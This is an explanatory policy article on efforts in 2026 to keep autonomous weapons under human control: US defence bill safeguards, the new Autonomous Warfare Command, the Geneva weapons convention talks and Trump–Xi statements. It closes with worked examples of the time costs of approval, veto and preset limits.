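The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology, but also wanted to write safeguards into law. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

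The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It also listed specific requirements to give the principle more content, and these would probably do more than either phrase. Several address problems from earlier cases:

| Requirement | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
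| Adequate monitoring data for the people in control | The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 had almost no independent information |
| A way to intervene or end an engagement, and fail-safe manual control | A faulty weapon could keep attacking wrong targets |
| Records of the data and logic behind each target | Investigators at Minab could have traced how the school became a target |
| A central record of failures and near misses | Tests had exposed Patriot's misclassifications, but crews' training left them out |

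Near misses are useful because they are more common than serious accidents. Suppose a weapon causes one serious accident and 24 near misses in a typical year, and a software update doubles both rates. Over the next six months, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.5 to 1, which would be impossible to distinguish from bad luck, but the expected number of near misses rises from 12 to 24, which would be hard to overlook.

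None of these requirements sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. The committee wants the Pentagon's office for operational testing to confirm that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The cut would probably either delay fielding or make the tests less thorough.

The committee would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so under its version AI could still help choose targets for a president who had only minutes to decide.

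The House Armed Services Committee went further on decision-support software. Its draft would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The extension would cover programs like Maven, which probably fall outside the directive now.

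Such software changes much more often than a missile does. If each of the dozens of changes to Maven since Minab had needed the same review as a new weapon, the improvements would have taken much longer to reach its users. A better rule would probably require full reviews of changes to how the software chooses targets, and quicker checks for a new warning or a corrected map.

These drafts aren't law. The House committee released a final version of the bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), but it still needed votes in both chambers. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, but no general framework for human judgment. Congress would more naturally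 put that in a later title, so its absence from these doesn't mean that negotiators dropped the Senate's safeguards.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress was working on the bill, Hegseth announced a new headquarters for the military's drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service and to both buy equipment and use it. He concluded from the war in Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars, and that a force needs a system for adapting quickly.

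The preparatory team, Project Agincourt, is named after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army used longbows to defeat the French. The argument is therefore mostly about force multiplication. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a weapon than the weapon costs.

Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the project's leaders aimed to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working version of the command by 1 October. They planned to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December, but added that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress didn't legislate. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its own draft would permit a similar command.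 The command could therefore start work before Congress or the Pentagon has settled the rules for its weapons.

Rapid adaptation may conflict with those rules, because the 2023 directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially. Suppose a company updates a drone's software every two weeks, and four updates a year are substantial enough to need a six-week review. The newest version would spend 24 weeks of the year waiting for approval. In Ukraine, where jamming and air defences change within months, the wait could make an update obsolete before anyone used it. But an update that lets a drone recognise new targets might also make it mistake a new type of civilian vehicle for a target, and the review is supposed to catch such errors. Faster tests would help with both problems, which is another reason to worry about the cut to the testing office.

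Some supporters of wider AI use still want a firm limit on it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in June that a person must remain the final decision-maker however the military uses AI agents.

### The Geneva conference

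International negotiators move much more slowly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. They failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Instead, they gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

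The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

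Russia is right that existing law applies. Attackers must already do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever weapon they use. But what is feasible depends on how much time the weapon leaves for checking. If a force buys a weapon that attacks two seconds after detecting something, nobody can verify each target, and the force could argue that checking wasn't feasible. Supporters of a treaty say that governments didn't design the laws of war for automated targeting decisions, and this seems to be a gap. One could read the existing duty as also covering the choice of weapon, but an explicit treaty rule would leave less room for argument.

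The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call to preserve "meaningful human control". It is concerned that someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, which makes it hard to judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful. The limits on targets, duration and area that it has proposed since 2021 would reduce this uncertainty.

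Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That seems fair, given how long the forum had talked without agreeing to draft an instrument. Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that would delay bans on weapons that target people. The two views are compatible, because the experts may produce a useful text, but the Pentagon is due to review its own directive at least twice before they finish.

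A binding treaty could also stop rivals from cutting human checks on their weapons to keep up with each other, but compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone waits for approval, and its owner could change that setting in software after they leave. Restrictions on visible features, such as where a country deploys its weapons, are therefore easier to enforce than restrictions on how an operator uses a screen. The latter are still useful because most armies train their soldiers to follow the rules their governments have accepted.

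### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which doesn't single out military decisions.

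If Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement goes further than the one between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could describe an officer who approves each attack, a supervisor with a veto or a commander who switched a system on the day before. The United States could probably accept all three without changing Directive 3000.09. The statement may still help officials negotiate something more precise, but it doesn't yet give either army a reason to slow down.

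### What each safeguard costs in time

The main proposals for keeping people in control are to have them approve each attack, monitor the weapon and be able to veto its attacks, or set limits in advance. These proposals differ in how much time they take and when.

Suppose 12 possible targets appear at once, and one officer needs 10 seconds to examine each.

| Safeguard | Delay before the last attack | Targets the officer can examine | What happens to the rest |
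|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | 120 seconds | 12 | None left |
| Veto within 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 | The weapon attacks them |
| Veto within 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 12 | None left |
| Limits set in advance | None | None | The weapon attacks those within the limits |

Approval takes the most time during the attack, and the delay grows with the number of targets. If the targets are missiles and the ship has only 60 seconds, the officer has time to approve firing on six of them, and the other six get through. A second officer would solve the problem but would require training another person. If the targets are factories, a delay of two minutes, or even two days, would usually matter very little.

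A veto saves time mainly by letting the weapon attack targets that nobody has examined. All the countdowns can run at the same time, but with a 30-second window, the officer can examine only three of the 12 targets. Examining them all requires a 120-second window, which is as long as approval takes. A veto is still valuable when mistakes are rare and obvious, because the officer can scan the display for the one contact that looks wrong, and one order can stop a fault that affects every target.

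Limits set in advance take no time during the attack. A commander might spend 20 minutes choosing the area, the types of target and the duration, and that time is the same whether the weapon later finds one target or 1,000. But the commander's information gets older in the meantime. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the directive would let the drones hunt for them one by one.

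After 20 minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres, which in many countries would include several towns. If the order expired after ten minutes, the drones could search only about 79 square kilometres, but they might never reach the tanks. A short time limit is therefore a good safeguard for a weapon near its target, but it could make a weapon that has to travel ineffective.

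Forces can also combine the safeguards. If nine of the 12 contacts are clearly missiles over open sea, a captain could let the system fire at those immediately and send the three doubtful ones to the officer. Examining three takes 30 seconds, the same delay as the short veto, but the officer uses that time on the contacts most likely to be mistakes. This works only if the software correctly identifies which contacts are doubtful. In 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and a system that made the same error with the same confidence would have fired without sending the contact to the officer.
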